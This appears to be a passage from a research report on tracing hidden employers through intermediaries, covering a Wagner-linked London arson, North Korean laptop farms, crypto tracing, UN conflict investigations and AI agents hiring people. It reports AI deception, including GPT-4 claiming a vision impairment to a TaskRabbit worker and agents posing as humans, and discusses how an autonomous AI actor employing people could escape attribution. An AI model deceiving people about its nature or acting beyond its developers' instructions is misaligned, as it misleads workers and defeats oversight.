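Police arrested Earl first, on 10 April, rather than working their way up from the men at the scene. They arrested Reeves and Mensah just over a week later, and Rose and Asmena in August. The judge did not explain how police had found Earl.

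The police learned little from the interviews that the judge mentions. Mensah made no comment. Ashton Evans, a drug dealer in South Wales who had bought cocaine from Earl and knew about the plans, claimed he had only been stringing Earl along to get a refund on some bad drugs. The police learned far more from messages. Mensah had streamed the fire live to Earl, and he and Reeves then spent weeks chasing Earl for payment. Reeves also boasted to a close friend that he was in touch with someone who had jobs for him from Wagner. Evans had received part of the warehouse's postcode three days before the fire.

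Some of the record was gone, however. Earl had told Evans to delete their messages, and Evans got rid of his phone after Earl's arrest. In Telegram's "secret chats", a message that one side deletes also disappears for the other.

Two kinds of evidence linked Earl to Wagner, one of which came from recruitment. Earl had joined a Telegram channel called "AP WAGNER CHAT" in June 2023. Another channel, Grey Zone, which the judge described as Wagner's mouthpiece, had more than 500,000 subscribers and published at least eight advertisements telling people in Europe to contact Privet Bot. Wagner could hardly have recruited strangers without publishing a way to reach it, and these advertisements tied the Privet Bot account to Wagner.

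The other evidence was the pattern of tasks. After the fire, Earl's contacts directed him to a restaurant and a wine shop in London owned by a Russian critic of President Putin. Earl also told someone that "they" would pay 35 thousand for burning a warehouse in the Czech Republic. Ten days after the London fire, an arsonist attacked a warehouse in Spain belonging to Meest, one of the two companies that used the London site. The men who drove to Leyton could not have seen this pattern, but an investigator with Earl's messages could. It fitted the interests of the Russian state much better than those of a drug dealer in Leicester.

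The judge concluded that Wagner had commissioned the attack and that the Russian leadership controlled Wagner by then. Her inference is well supported, but her remarks do not identify anyone behind either account, and she noted that the scheme had not exposed any Russian national to discovery or capture. "Privet" is Russian for "hi", and "Bot" in a username is not evidence that software was replying. A human handler was by far the most likely explanation in early 2024. Even so, Earl had never needed to meet whoever was giving him instructions, and the evidence linking the account to Wagner would have been the same if Wagner had used a model to write some of the replies.

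### Ninety laptops in Arizona

North Korea's government raises money by getting its IT workers hired by foreign companies under false identities. Companies usually send remote workers a laptop at home, so the North Koreans need somebody in the country where the worker claims to live to receive the laptop and keep it running. This intermediary hides the worker from the employer, the reverse of the warehouse example.

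Christina Chapman hosted laptops for North Korean IT workers at her home in Arizona between October 2020 and October 2023, according to TechNadu's *US Resident Sentenced for Leading $17M North Korean IT Worker Fraud Scheme*. The scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans and made more than $17 million. Workers who were supposedly in the United States were abroad, using the machines in Chapman's house. A Justice Department photograph in The Record's *Arizona woman sentenced to 8.5 years for running North Korean laptop farm* shows laptops with notes identifying the company and stolen identity for each.

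Authorities found 90 laptops when they searched the house in 2023. The laptops and Chapman's notes made the scheme much easier to reconstruct. Each company saw only what looked like its own employee, but the laptops connected the employees to one another. Chapman presumably kept the notes because nobody could run so many false identities from memory. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Woman Gets Eight Years for Part in $17m North Korean Scheme* reports that she had also sent 49 devices abroad, some of them to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The shipments are good evidence of where the workers were, but on their own they would also be consistent with the workers belonging to a Chinese fraud gang.

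Chapman pleaded guilty to wire fraud, money laundering and identity theft but claimed not to have known that a sanctioned country was involved, according to Fortune (2025). She may have been lying, but a host can do the job with an address, a supply of laptops and a monthly fee, without knowing who the client is. If she was telling the truth, the physical evidence in her house was more useful than anything she could say about her employers.

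WYSU (2025) quotes an official as saying that even North Korea cannot succeed without willing US helpers. Relying on these helpers also gives investigators places to search, and in June 2025 US authorities announced raids on 29 other laptop farms. An AI system that needed people to keep its equipment would have a similar weakness, if someone had the authority and a reason to search where it was kept.

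### Following the money

Payments can give investigators leads even when the hired person knows nothing about the employer. If the employer pays in a cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin, investigators can consult a public ledger of every payment. The ledger identifies payers and recipients only by addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers. An investigator might start with an address found on a recruiter's phone and look for others that the same party controls.

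Address clustering groups Bitcoin addresses that appear to share an owner. A single payment can draw on money held at several addresses, and whoever makes it normally needs the secret key to each, so analysts assume that one owner controls them all. If one payment draws on addresses A and B, and a later payment draws on B and C, they put A, B and C in the same cluster. The assumption can fail because several people can combine their money in a single payment, and a company may hold the keys for thousands of customers.

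To attach a name to a cluster, investigators look for transactions between it and a business that identifies its customers. The most useful such business is usually an exchange, which swaps cryptocurrency for ordinary money and may hold identity documents, bank details and login records that police can often compel it to hand over. Investigators can also follow the wages forward to the point where a worker or broker converts them into money that can be spent locally. A broker may remember a regular customer, but is more likely to know the recruiter than the employer.

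Outside monitors can do the clustering themselves because the ledger is public, but they need help with the rest. The trail may end in cash, at an exchange that refuses to cooperate, or at a service that pools its customers' money so that nobody can match incoming payments to outgoing ones.

In the London case, the difficulty was instead working out how much Wagner had paid. Earl told a psychiatrist he had received 5,000 euros in cryptocurrency for the arson. His phone held a screenshot of a £58,425 cryptocurrency balance, but he was also a drug dealer, so the balance did not show how much had come from Wagner. Reeves said he had been promised £8,000, and Mensah said Reeves had offered him £20,000. According to LBC, the men who carried out the attack never received the money.

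According to Fortune (2025), the court in the Arizona case ordered Chapman to forfeit $284,000 that was due to the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help. The two sums distinguish her share from her clients', which is evidence of who was working for whom.

Even a complete payment trail leads only to a person or an account. Investigators used to be able to treat owning an account as evidence of deciding to make its payments, at least until someone reported a theft. That inference is less reliable when an AI agent has a company card, because the agent can decide to make a payment itself. Investigators could correctly trace a wage to the company that owns the card and still not know whether anyone there had chosen to hire the person who received it.

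### When software does the hiring

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had got a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment, so he did not know he was talking to an AI.

Testers from the Alignment Research Center did much of the work in this episode, which people often cite as an AI hiring a human on its own. They had pointed the model towards TaskRabbit, and a person operated the site for it because it could not browse the web. The model came up with the excuse itself. If the worker had complained, an investigator would have found the testers' account and people who could explain what had happened.

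RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people directly. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up within weeks, by the platform's own count. Some of its tasks would look ordinary to a bystander. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper on agents that hire people, mentions one to survey the quality of a high school in Haiti.

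Workers on the site had little chance of knowing who was hiring them. In February, *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined 303 tasks and found that 99 came through channels meant for software. Yet the site's records listed the poster as "human" for 300 of the 303, including all 99. Few of these tasks had led to any work, since fewer than 3 per cent of the places on offer had been filled.

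Mehta and Deshkumar acknowledge that a task sent through a software channel need not come from an AI, but they also report evidence of automation. One account posted 20 tasks, typically 28 seconds apart. Another system asked workers to phone a public library and send what they learned to an address where software would collect it. A simple script could do either of these things. In a more striking case, an account advertised for someone to design a robot body and explained, "I need a body." Either an agent was writing about itself or a person was joking, and the listing doesn't show which.

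The labels had changed by the end of May but were not much more informative. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) studied 779 tasks, almost all on RentAHuman, and found 72 whose label named an agent or a bot as the poster, from only 20 display names. YeckehZaare cautions that the labels, which come from users or the platform, cannot show who designed, supervised or benefited from a task.

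The same study also measured how much proof these employers want, which is more useful to an investigator. About 37 per cent of the tasks required a photograph and 31 per cent required proof of the worker's identity. An employer that cannot visit has to ask for evidence that the work is done, and the worker may keep a copy. Earl's contacts were in the same position, and Earl wanted full video of any reconnaissance. Tasks labelled as coming from an agent or a bot were more likely to involve physical action, proof of location or repeated checks (75 per cent, against 55 per cent of those labelled human), but YeckehZaare chose that comparison after seeing the data and treats it as a hypothesis.

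A company or developer is usually behind an agent on RentAHuman, according to JURIST. This fits the experience of a reporter named Rogers, who spent two days on the site and earned nothing, The Decoder reports. An agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, then sent ten messages in 24 hours when he hesitated. Every task he tried was advertising for AI startups.

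Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, is the clearest case of an AI managing staff. The AI research company Andon Labs signed the lease, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna advertised the jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some of them work after one call of five to 15 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Luna said that being AI-run was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing", and it did not always tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked.

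The staff did find out. Felix Johnson, one of the first two, told reporters he was impressed and "a little jarred" after his interview, Moneywise reports. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Investigators who traced those wages would reach Andon Labs, the company whose system it is, but they would need its logs to learn that nobody there had picked Johnson.

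Those logs also show how hard it can be to tell who made a decision. Luna was widely reported to have dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written the attendance policy but lost track of it, so Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed and carried out the recommendation, so the worker would have heard the news from a person.

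### Would a worker notice?

People who deal with an unseen employer mostly do so in writing, where they are poor at recognizing an AI. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had participants chat for five minutes with a person and an AI at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73 per cent of the time when it had instructions to adopt a humanlike persona. They picked GPT-4o, which had no such instructions, only 21 per cent of the time, so the result depends heavily on the model's instructions as well as on the model itself.

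Working together does not seem to help much. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), people completed tasks by text in groups of three and then judged whether each teammate was human. The study measured their success as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of AI teammates that people correctly called AI, F is the share of human teammates they wrongly called AI, and z converts each share into a position on a normal curve. A d′ of 0 means guessing. The study's d′ was 0.117, which was not reliably different from 0. Based on the study's counts, excluding "not sure" answers, people called about 38 per cent of AI teammates and about 33 per cent of human teammates AI.

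Dividing the first share by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1. If a recruiter in a similar position told an investigator, "I think it was a machine," his opinion should hardly change the investigator's mind.

False suspicion is common too. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) reports on online discussions with and without AI participants. In every condition, 61 to 66 per cent of people thought an AI had taken part, including 61 per cent of those whose discussion had none. As more people come to expect AI everywhere, investigators will probably hear this suspicion about many human employers.

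A test outside the laboratory had a similar result. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on Change My View, a debating forum on Reddit, without telling its users. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The researchers' draft paper reported that users never raised the concern that AI might have written the comments. Reddit later said it had detected many of the accounts, but it could examine account activity as well as the text, which ordinary readers could not. In 2026, an agent run by the UK AI Security Institute also posed as people when dealing with a software maintainer.

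An AI is easier to recognize when it speaks. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), none of the speech systems tested passed as human. Participants with the most experience of AI judged correctly 78.8 per cent of the time and those with the least 64.2 per cent, so a guard who has rarely used AI might be a less reliable witness than an office worker who uses it often. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset* (2026), 80.5 per cent of participants said they had realized within ten seconds that they were on a video call with an AI, but that figure is hard to trust because the question revealed that it was one.

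Most of these were short conversations, but a manager might deal with the same employer for months and see its mistakes. Luna tried to hire a painter for its San Francisco shopfront and chose one in Afghanistan. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on sale. One employee told Pirate Wires (2026) that his boss was "a damn near non-entity." An investigator would learn more by asking workers for specific incidents like these than by asking whether the employer seemed human. But people also make absurd orders and neglect their staff, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. A guard who takes orders from a local manager would have no such incidents to report, since he never deals with the AI.

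### Reasons to stop asking

Each intermediary also gives investigators a human explanation that may seem complete but accounts only for the intermediary's own conduct. Police found cocaine at Earl's home and evidence of a profitable drug business. If his Telegram records had disappeared, investigators could reasonably have treated the fire as a dispute between criminals. Payment explains why Chapman hosted laptops and why a guard stands outside a warehouse, but not why anyone wanted the work done.

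The intermediaries are also the best chance of learning more about who employs them. Mensah and Reeves argued about money in writing for weeks, Reeves boasted, and Chapman labelled her laptops. An employer that acted only through software would have left none of this evidence.

Investigators could get much of this evidence because the work was criminal. Police could arrest Earl and search his phone, and a court could order Chapman to give up the money. The warehouse guard may have broken no law, and even if he has, a collapsed state may have no police to question him. He might answer a researcher's questions openly, but he could only give his manager's name.

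## What can outside monitors establish in a collapsed state?

A warehouse guard who can name only his manager is still a useful witness, because outside monitors can compare his account with evidence collected without local permission. Fighters and drivers post videos, ships and aircraft broadcast their positions, and commercial satellites photograph the warehouse. UN experts, journalists and research groups have used such evidence extensively in Libya, Sudan and Myanmar, where governments have lost control of much of their territory.

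### What remote evidence can show

Fully attributing an event in a conflict means establishing that it happened, who was present, who supplied them, and who gave the orders. Most remote evidence helps establish only one or two of these.

| Evidence | What it shows best | What it usually leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | That something happened, and some of the equipment | Who was in charge |
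| Posted video and photographs | Who was present | Who sent them |
| Flight and ship tracks | A possible supply route | The cargo and who paid for it |
| Weapon markings | The manufacturer, sometimes the first buyer | How the weapon reached its user |
| Interviews | Who was present and who recruited them | Anyone the witness never dealt with |
| Leaked documents | Payments, supplies and sometimes orders | Whether the document is genuine |

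In October 2025, the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), the paramilitary group fighting Sudan's army, captured the city of El Fasher. Yale University researchers found objects the size of human bodies and what looked like blood in satellite images from the following days. Fox News' *Trump has 'leverage' to stop Sudan killings* (2025) reports that they concluded the images were consistent with systematic mass killing. The researchers also identified a CH-95 drone. One of them, Nathaniel Raymond, said the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had supplied it to the RSF, but a picture of a drone can't show who delivered it, and the UAE denies arming the group.

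Sometimes an image doesn't even identify the weapon. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya investigates breaches of the arms embargo on that country. Its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021) describes an attack in June 2020 that killed 17 civilians in or near their homes. The images left no doubt about the explosions, but they were not sharp enough for the panel to identify the type or origin of the munitions.

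Posted videos are better for identifying people and vehicles. The Centre for Information Resilience, which investigates conflicts from public sources, found the same armed Land Cruisers in a camp in the Libyan desert and later in Zamzam, a displacement camp in Darfur that the RSF attacked in April 2025. The vehicles had no number plates. According to allAfrica's *Sudan*, the researchers matched them by model, weapons, water containers and spray-painted numbers, and also recognized a senior RSF commander. This is strong evidence that the RSF used both places, though the Centre called the desert camp only a "likely" rear base.

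Ship and aircraft tracks can reveal a supply route without revealing the customer. The UN panel listed about 100 suspicious flights that the Kazakh airline Azee Air operated in early 2020, mostly from the UAE to Libya. It could not identify who had chartered many of them, because the airline did not hand over the contracts. The panel did obtain papers for nine flights, and for one of these the air waybill named a foundation as the recipient of the cargo, while the manifest named a unit of the UAE's armed forces.

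Weapon fragments often lead to a manufacturer, who may be able to name a buyer. A Serbian company confirmed to the panel that it had supplied the UAE with a type of mortar bomb that later reached forces loyal to Khalifa Haftar, a commander based in eastern Libya. But weapons change hands, and the panel cautions that the country of manufacture may have had no part in a violation. It named no responsible party for some Iranian missiles and Bulgarian mortar bombs on the other side of the war. In 2019, UN experts identified a Chinese-made Blue Arrow missile from photographs of debris near Tripoli. Nobody had used that type in Libya before, but Shephard Media's *Libya air strikes point to possible UAE involvement, says UN report* calls the link to the UAE only possible.

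Leaked documents come closest to showing who gave an order. In November 2019, the panel found images on social media of three internal letters from the government in Tripoli. In two of them, the interior minister asked the central bank to send 70.4 million and 169 million euros to a Turkish arms group. The panel considered it almost certain that the money was for military equipment. But forgery is always a risk. The panel dismissed media reports about another leaked document, which suggested that RSF fighters were in Libya, as inaccurate or fabricated. It also concluded that an aircraft trader had given it fake papers for a sale.

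### What investigators lose when the state collapses

One of the panel's best cases depended on a court system outside Libya. On 24 January 2020, the cargo ship *Bana* left the Turkish port of Mersin, supposedly for Tunisia. It then stopped broadcasting its position for about 62 hours, roughly 33 hours longer than it needed for the distance. A fuel receipt showed that it had been in Tripoli, and the panel identified a Turkish frigate escorting it.

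The track could not show what the ship was carrying. But the *Bana* sailed on to Genoa, where Italian authorities seized it and arrested the captain. Three crew members testified that the ship had carried tanks, rocket launchers and other military equipment, along with ten Turkish soldiers, and that Libyan and Turkish military personnel had supervised the unloading. The panel also obtained the crew's photographs. Much less would probably be known if the ship had gone straight back to Turkey.

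A collapsed state cannot provide most of what the Italian authorities provided. Investigators there would typically lose:

- arrests and formal questioning of people in the hiring chain
- seized phones and computers, which may hold the employer's original instructions
- company and property registers, which may show who owns or rents a building
- phone registers, which may connect a number with a customer
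- court orders for bank and phone records
- a national computer-incident team, which collects reports of network intrusions and can ask the owner of a suspicious machine to examine it

Phones and company files matter most for identifying an employer, because they hold records of its instructions, contracts and payments. Satellites and cameras record what is outdoors. In the London warehouse case, the link to Wagner came mainly from Dylan Earl's messages. A satellite image of the burned warehouse would have shown the damage but not who had paid for it.

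Copies of some records may survive abroad, at a messaging company, a cryptocurrency exchange or a bank, but an outside monitor first has to persuade someone with legal powers to request them. Even a working state may refuse to help. When the Libya panel requested shipping documents, it usually got no answer or very little information, and it criticized Jordan, Turkey and the UAE for not providing details.

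### The air strikes on Tripoli, 2014

On 17 August 2014, while rival militias were fighting for Tripoli, unidentified aircraft bombed up to a dozen sites in the city. The sites belonged to a militia from Misrata and its Islamist allies. McGregor (2014), in *Egypt, the UAE and Arab Military Intervention in Libya*, writes that the strikes killed six people and destroyed a small arms depot. A second round of strikes followed within days.

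Somebody had clearly bombed the militias, and the choice of targets suggested an enemy of the Islamists, which left several possible culprits. The Islamist forces accused Egypt and the UAE, but as a party to the war, they had an interest in blaming foreign governments that opposed them.

Their accusation turned out to be right. On 25 August, *The New York Times* reported that the two countries had carried out the strikes together. The Peninsula's *UAE, Egypt 'plot' Tripoli strikes* (2014) says the newspaper relied on four senior American officials. DW's *Secret UAE Libya airstrikes* (2014) says two officials then confirmed the report to the news agency AFP on condition of anonymity. Dawn's *UAE jets secretly hit militant targets in Libya* (2014) explains that the UAE provided the warplanes, refuelling aircraft and crews, and Egypt provided the bases.

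The officials had information that outside monitors lacked. The Aviationist's *Egypt and UAE Air Force jets behind mysterious airstrikes on Islamist militias* (2014) notes that American aircraft had been flying surveillance missions in the area, which may have helped. Neither Egypt nor the UAE had told Washington in advance. An Emirati official said his country had "no reaction" to the report, while Egypt's foreign minister denied any "direct" role.

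The public learned who was responsible about a week after the first strike, but had to trust anonymous officials. The case is encouraging because it shows that foreign intelligence services can identify an actor when people on the ground cannot. However, those services have strong reasons to track military aircraft and much less reason to track the wages of a few warehouse guards.

### Did a drone choose its own targets?

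The dispute over the Kargu-2 is closer to the problem of recognizing an AI. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone that dives into its target and explodes. An operator can fly it by hand, or it can steer itself with a camera and image-recognition software. In 2020, forces of the UN-backed government in Tripoli pursued Haftar's retreating troops with drones and other weapons. In its 2021 report, the UN panel called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon, "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition."

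The panel described what the weapons had been programmed to be able to do, but it didn't establish that any particular drone attacked without a connection to its operator. News organizations nonetheless soon suggested that a machine might have hunted people on its own for the first time. In the same passage, the panel attributed the attacks to remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons, as well as other loitering munitions, which circle an area before striking, and it didn't match any weapon with a particular attack. The panel also didn't say for certain that autonomous weapons had killed anyone, as the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out.

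The published evidence for the Kargu-2's presence in Libya is stronger than the evidence for how the drones were programmed. The panel listed the Kargu-2 among weapons that had reached the Tripoli government's forces, dated its identification to 27 May 2020 and held Turkey responsible for the transfer. But it gave no specific source for its statement about the programming, only a general note that this part of the report drew on confidential military sources, UN reporting, published work and the panel's own analysis. TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* attributes the allegation to people whose names the panel kept confidential. The panel did cite a single confidential source for the sentence after its statement about the programming, but that sentence is about electronic jamming.

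Better photographs would probably not have settled the matter. In a Verge article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the analyst Zak Kallenborn says that a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether it is flying autonomously or under manual control. Observers would therefore be about equally likely to see the same drone and wreckage in either case, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. *Libya's UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, adds that even examining the weapon's internal parts would not always show what it could do. The operators' account or a record of their radio traffic might have been more informative.

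Experts read the passage differently. Kallenborn thought it "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to find targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London accepted that they could work autonomously but did not think anyone knew whether they had. He noted that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the same fighting, which made it harder to say what had caused any particular casualty.

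Turkey rejected the claim. Ozgur Guleryuz, chief executive of the manufacturer, STM, said an operator has to press a button before the drone attacks, according to The EurAsian Times. Demir, a Turkish official, said the country's forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order. Both had obvious reasons to deny that the weapon was out of human control. STM had advertised the drone's machine-learning software as effective against vehicles and people, but a sales claim is poor evidence of what happened in a battle.

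Proof that a drone had picked its own target would have shown that software ran the last part of the attack. It would have given investigators no reason to conclude that nobody had ordered the attack, because people had programmed the drones and sent them after enemy troops.

### How investigators identified Myanmar's scam compounds

Investigators have been more successful with the scam compounds in eastern Myanmar, where militias control much of the border with Thailand. Criminal groups there hold workers in guarded sites and make them defraud people online. The Strategist's *Cyberfraud epicentre* (2025) reports that the border had 11 dedicated compounds at the time of the 2021 military coup and that the number has grown since. IBTimes UK's *Exposed* describes drone images of construction at 27 or more compounds.

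Satellite images helped researchers find and monitor the sites. According to PBS's *Myanmar has declared a zero tolerance policy for cyberscams*, the research organization C4ADS examined 21 known compounds in 2025 and found that 14 had expanded or started new construction since January. The Centre for Information Resilience (2026) divides the buildings into five types, which include fortified parks, prison-like blocks and casinos. All share confinement, surveillance and limits on the workers' movement. Many newer compounds look like apartment buildings, DVB reports, so an analyst who relied on architecture alone could easily miss them or suspect the wrong building.

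Internet connections provided another clue. In February 2025, Thailand cut electricity to compounds across the border and tried to disrupt other services they depended on. In *The Monthly Roundup*, Ruser describes their growing reliance on Starlink, the satellite internet service. That October, Myanmar's military displayed Starlink equipment it had seized at KK Park, one of the best-known compounds. Heavy internet use fits online fraud, but it would also fit a legitimate call centre or an AI system with computers to run.

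Survivors described being held inside the compounds, and some said they had passed through a series of recruiters, drivers and local fixers on the way. Financial records then helped investigators name people above the guards and managers. The United States has sanctioned nine people and companies with links to the compound town of Shwe Kokko and the Chinese crime boss She Zhijiang. BioCatch's *Exposing Asia's shadow banking ecosystem* names the Dongmei Investment Group as the company that financed another compound, Dongmei Park, but BioCatch sells fraud-detection services, so its article is better treated as a lead than as proof.

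Together, this evidence identified an industry. Experts told AFP that Chinese-led crime syndicates that had moved from gambling into online fraud ran most of the centres in Myanmar and Cambodia (PTV News, *Myanmar scam centers booming despite crackdown, using Musk’s Starlink*). Much of the best evidence was outside Myanmar. Survivors crossed into Thailand, the syndicates moved money through other countries, and Americans alone lost an estimated $10 billion in a year to scams from Southeast Asia. So many people in countries with working police forces had reason to complain or investigate.

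### The militia at the gate

The Karen Border Guard Force, a militia, protects KK Park, but syndicates own the fraud business inside it. *Checkpoints conflict and scam logistics* (Peng, 2026) combines fieldwork with satellite images and finds that the militia kept control of the gateway at Myawaddy despite Thai enforcement, international sanctions and advances by a rival armed group. An investigator who asks who controls KK Park will soon hear, correctly, about the militia, but would miss the syndicates by stopping there.

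Dealing with the wrong local force can have serious consequences. In early 2025, Thai authorities arranged the first returns of trafficked workers with the Democratic Karen Benevolent Army, a militia that ran a handful of the scam centres. ASPI's *Scamland Myanmar* (2025) says that for months the authorities ignored people trafficked by other armed groups, mainly the Border Guard Force. Thousands remained stranded at the border. The authorities had correctly identified one militia's role but didn't have a complete picture of the industry.

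Remote investigators tend to identify local forces before decision-makers because the local forces are visible. Fighters wear badges, drive recognizable vehicles and control the roads, while the person who pays them may never enter the country. Conflict databases also have a category for militias. Once investigators have recorded a militia's name, they may see little need to ask who else was involved.

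Recent investigations in Sudan have got further, but they have the same difficulty establishing responsibility at the top. In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission described a network of people and companies in the UAE, Chad, Libya and Somalia that had supplied the RSF. It also found that up to 2,000 Colombian contractors had helped operate drones and other advanced weapons, as The Straits Times' *Foreign support, drones fuel Sudan war and possible war crimes* (2026) reports. An advocacy group's summary in allAfrica's *Sudan* (2026) adds that the mission found no evidence of Colombian state responsibility. The mission concluded that people and companies linked to the UAE had played a significant part, but the UAE's government rejected the allegations.

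The mission could therefore say a good deal about who operated the drones and how equipment reached them. It had a harder time establishing which government, if any, had decided to send the contractors. Their nationality didn't show this, just as knowing that a warehouse guard is Sudanese or Libyan would not identify his employer.

### Countries that many people watch

Some countries with very weak governments still get close attention. The UN Human Rights Office counted more than 1,630 civilians killed by drone strikes in Sudan between January and October 2026 (Bernacchi, 2026, *Drone Strikes Killed More Than 1,630 Civilians in Sudan*). The Yale team monitored the siege of El Fasher for 18 months before the city fell. Aid workers, journalists and foreign intelligence services also collected information, and the warring parties had reasons to expose each other's suppliers.

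Rival accusations can be useful even when they are selective. The army has long accused the RSF of receiving foreign help, and the UN mission found that the army itself had used foreign drones in attacks that hit civilian sites. The National's *UN report finds Sudanese Armed Forces used foreign-supplied drones in attacks* (2026) emphasizes the findings against the army. The newspaper is based in the UAE, which is accused of helping the RSF, so readers have good reason to be wary of its emphasis. The UN findings it reports are still evidence.

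Journalists sometimes find evidence before official investigators confirm it. Il Foglio's *A UN report exposes the failures of Operation Irini on arms trafficking* (2026) says the newspaper had photographed evidence of an illegal diesel shipment from Libya to the UAE. A UN panel later confirmed the shipment and found that smugglers had hidden the fuel in flexible bladders inside 22 containers. The panel also traced 26 vehicles from the port of Misrata to a particular Libyan armed group.

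The panel's 2021 report includes a case that resembles the warehouse example even more closely. Black Shield, a security company in the UAE, recruited 611 Sudanese people under false pretences and sent 276 of them to Libya without telling them where they were going. They were supposed to guard oil installations, but they protested and left after six days. The panel identified the company, the two Sudanese firms that had recruited them, the training camp and the Libyan battalion that had assigned their task.

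Outsiders can sometimes identify who hired a group of guards, even in a country at war. In the Black Shield case, the guards had a reason to complain, the company had an address, and military officers had supervised the training. Local guards paid fairly for quiet work would have less to complain about. A rival faction might still draw attention to them, but it would probably accuse an existing enemy.

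## Would an AI employing people in a collapsed state be taken for a familiar human actor?

An AI employing people in a collapsed state would probably be taken for a familiar human actor, at least at first. UN experts could work out who had hired the Black Shield guards because the employer was a company with an address and recruiters. If the employer were an AI system, the same kind of inquiry would lead to a broker, a militia or a payment account, and an analyst could reasonably stop there. How long the mistake lasted would depend on what else the analyst could observe and how seriously anyone took the possibility of an AI employer.

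### A hypothetical site

In this invented case, a walled compound stands outside a town in a collapsed state. It has armed guards, several large generators and a row of satellite internet dishes. About 30 people work there. An employer none of them has met pays them in cryptocurrency, and a local manager passes on instructions he receives by text message. The site earns money online, though the guards cannot say how. A foreign analyst has satellite images, interviews with two former guards and a few of the payment addresses.

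Five explanations seem worth comparing. The site could belong to a proxy, meaning a local group or company that works for a foreign government. It could be a militia's business. It could be a scam centre or a mining operation, where computers earn cryptocurrency by processing transactions. A criminal could be running it with AI agents, or an AI actor could be running it.

In the table, "yes" means the explanation predicts the observation, "maybe" means the observation might or might not occur, and "no" means the observation would be surprising. The entries are judgements, not measurements.

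| Observation | Foreign state's proxy | Militia business | Scam or mining operation | Criminal using AI agents | AI actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armed guards | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generators and satellite internet | Yes | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wages in cryptocurrency | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Staff have never met the employer | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
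| Online income | Maybe | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Work that serves one government's interests | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| An owner takes out profits for personal use | Maybe | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Software chooses and sends the instructions | Maybe | No | Maybe | Yes | Yes |
| Orders continue after every known boss has gone | Maybe | No | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Complete logs show that no person ordered this course of action | No | No | No | No | Yes |

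The analyst has only the first five observations. They count somewhat against a militia business, because people who work for a militia usually know who its commander is. They don't distinguish between the last two columns, which are identical down to the sixth row. A scam or mining operation fits nearly as well, and analysts have seen many scam compounds, so they would probably give the site that label.

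Evidence in the lower half of the table would be more useful, but it is harder to get and not always as clear as a "no" suggests. The row about profits is an example. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) discusses AI agents that pay for their own operation and describes three ways of arranging their money. Each copy of the agent might keep what it earns, all copies might share a wallet with the developer, or each might send the developer a share of its surplus. In the last two arrangements, the developer could grow rich from a system he no longer directs, and investigators who traced the money to him would have good reason to think he was in charge.

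The last row has a similar difficulty. Qu and colleagues describe a "launch-and-detach" agent, which keeps running after its developer loses interest. Suppose a developer tells an agent to make money and then forgets about it, and two months later the agent decides to rent a compound and hire guards. Its logs would begin with a human instruction, but no instruction would mention a compound. It would be natural to call the agent an AI actor, since no person ordered this, but people could reasonably disagree about how much an instruction like "make money" covers.

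### What each sign is worth

The calculation about VoidLink's developers used the odds form of Bayes' rule. With A for an AI actor, H for any of the four human explanations and E for the evidence, the rule is

P(A | E) / P(H | E) = [P(A) / P(H)] × [P(E | A) / P(E | H)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one in 1,000 sites like this one belongs to an AI actor. The odds start at 1 to 999. If the analyst observes something ten times as likely with an AI actor as with a human employer, the odds become 10 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent. The table shows how this probability changes with the evidence and the starting odds.

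| Probability beforehand | Evidence | Odds afterwards | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | One sign with a ratio of 10 | 10 to 999 | About 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Three independent signs with a ratio of 10 each | 1,000 to 999 | About 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Three independent signs with a ratio of 2 each | 8 to 999 | About 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | Three independent signs with a ratio of 10 each | 1,000 to 99,999 | About 1% |
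| Zero | Any number of signs | 0 | 0% |

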